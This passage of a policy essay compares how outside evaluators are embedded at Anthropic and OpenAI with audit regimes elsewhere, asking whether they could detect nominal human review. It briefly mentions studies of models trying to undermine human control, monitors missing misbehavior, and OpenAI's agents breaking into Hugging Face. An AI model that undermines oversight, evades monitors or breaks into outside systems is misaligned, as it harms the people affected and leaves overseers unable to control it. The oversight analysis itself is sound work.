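A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the unredacted report on Anthropic's research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on December 4 because the information could help other developers, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. If Anthropic agreed, the committee could at least compare METR's conclusions with METR's evidence. That would still be a weaker check than the one in Gujarat, where another team went back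 to the plant and repeated the measurements.

#### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, covers four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the details and states that its access is not "employee-like". For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and approves each Transluce staff member involved.

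Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and office space. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is part of OpenAI's own governance.

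Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Many AI safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

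The White House Accord lets each company choose its own outside auditor. If the company also pays the auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system. Auditors may still do honest work, but they will have a reason to keep the client happy.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Auditors under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The company |
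| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but free computing, devices and office space | Presumably from the company |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, tests and documents | Depends on the contract |
| Notice | Anthropic knows that METR is there, but not necessarily what it will examine | OpenAI knows the dates and most of the material | Depends on the contract |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | Depends on the contract |
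| Freedom to publish | No veto by Anthropic | Own report, but nothing about internal-only models | Depends on the contract |

### Whether they could detect nominal review

METR's position at Anthropic is the best suited for testing human review. If its staff can open the review logs, they could measure review times, reread approvals and interview the reviewers, and with Anthropic's help they could plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. So far, METR's published work there has dealt with other questions, such as the pace of research and the risks from particular models.

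OpenAI's program is less suited to this because its assessments focus on the models, their training and the systems that monitor them. Two of the assessments could produce useful evidence by accident. Apollo is checking whether models have tried to undermine control during internal use, and METR is looking for misbehavior that existing tests and monitors missed in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. If either finds a harmful action that a person had approved, the approval would be evidence of weak review, much as a company restating its accounts is evidence of a weak audit. Transluce is judging the quality of tests of models, which reveals little about whether people read what they approve, and Goodfire's work reveals even less.

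An auditor under the Accord could test human review if the contract provided for it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could verify. Cotra is concerned with the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled method of measurement. Human review is easier to audit. For example, a company could claim that its reviewers catch at least 90 percent of planted errors of a certain kind, and an evaluator could test that.

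The work would also take a manageable amount of staff time. METR's eleven-week assessment took roughly 1,100 hours, which is enough to test 110 reviewers if each test takes ten hours, as rereading 300 prescription renewals would. Reviewing an AI agent's code takes much longer than reading a renewal, so the same hours would cover fewer reviewers at an AI company. Trade secrets should also be less of an obstacle, because competitors would learn very little from a statement that reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted errors. But under Transluce's terms, even that result would stay secret if the reviewers had been checking a model that OpenAI used only internally.

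### Permanent presence and surprise

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies. Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Those tests could not have caught incidents that arose earlier, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many risks also depend on how a company behaves, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. A visitor sees mostly what the company has prepared, but an evaluator who is there every week can see how staff handle warnings on a busy day.

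The main argument against permanent inspectors is that they may grow close to the people they inspect. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke all of its authority. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

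Gyges wrote before METR's November reports, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic counts somewhat against the charge. Bank supervision shows that companies can operate with an inspector in the building, but not that the inspector stays independent. The Gujarat audits don't settle the question either, because although the auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, they spent about three days a year at each plant. An inspector who eats lunch with the staff every day may find it harder to accuse them of not doing their jobs.

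An inspector with legal authority would be harder to dismiss than METR, but would still face political pressure, as the PCAOB did in 2025.

#### How much notice matters

Notice matters most when people can still change what the inspector will measure. KPMG's staff used the leaked inspection list to edit audit files that were still open. If Dr. Lee's past approvals are locked, the clinic can't improve them before an inspection, so an inspector can announce a visit to reread them without losing much. Tests with seeded errors need to be unannounced, because reviewers who know one is coming can check more carefully than usual.

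A permanent inspector can't make surprise visits, but it can still choose what to examine without giving notice, only if it can open records without asking. Whenever Transluce asks OpenAI for something new, OpenAI learns what Transluce is looking for. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, which should discourage refusals, but OpenAI will still have advance notice of what Transluce wants to examine.

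Gujarat's system avoided much of this problem by announcing how often repeat measurements would happen but keeping the dates secret. A clinic could similarly tell its physicians that about 3 percent of their cases are tests without saying when the tests will appear, so the physicians would have no announced week in which to be careful. The people who run the tests should not work alongside the physicians, because local testers at American airports had trouble staying anonymous.

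Even an unannounced inspection needs a sound test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, emphasized that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. If a second evaluator can repeat the first one's test, they can catch honest mistakes and results skewed by the first evaluator's closeness to the company.

### People who report from inside

Insiders gave the first warning in several of the audit and insurance cases, often because they knew how their colleagues worked when nobody was watching. Such people can talk to an embedded evaluator without going to the press. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, although someone who has signed false approvals may stay silent for fear of punishment.

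According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo's terms at OpenAI don't let it publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee can be wrong or have a grudge. But suppose an employee tells an evaluator that the people who check warnings about the company's AI agents close hundreds of them unread. To get an attestation, the evaluator has to tell the company what the employee said. If only four people could have known it, the company could probably work out who talked. It is safer to treat the tip as a reason to check the logs, and to publish how many warnings each person closed per hour instead of the employee's claim. The evaluator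 can do this only if the agreement includes access to the logs.

Whistleblowers cost a regulator little and can reveal pressure or shortcuts that no file contains, but the regulator can't schedule their reports. If nobody reports a problem, the review may be sound, or everyone may be afraid to speak. Repeated tests are more dependable because they don't require anyone to come forward.

Utah could combine these methods for prescription renewals more easily than anyone could at an AI company. It could charge the companies a flat fee, use the money to pay outside physicians, assign them to clinics at random and have other physicians repeat a fifth of their checks without notice. Clinic staff could report problems directly to the state. Many physicians are qualified to reread a renewal, so the state would have a large pool to draw from. Random assignment would do less at AI companies because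 few organizations can evaluate the most advanced systems, and one of them, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.
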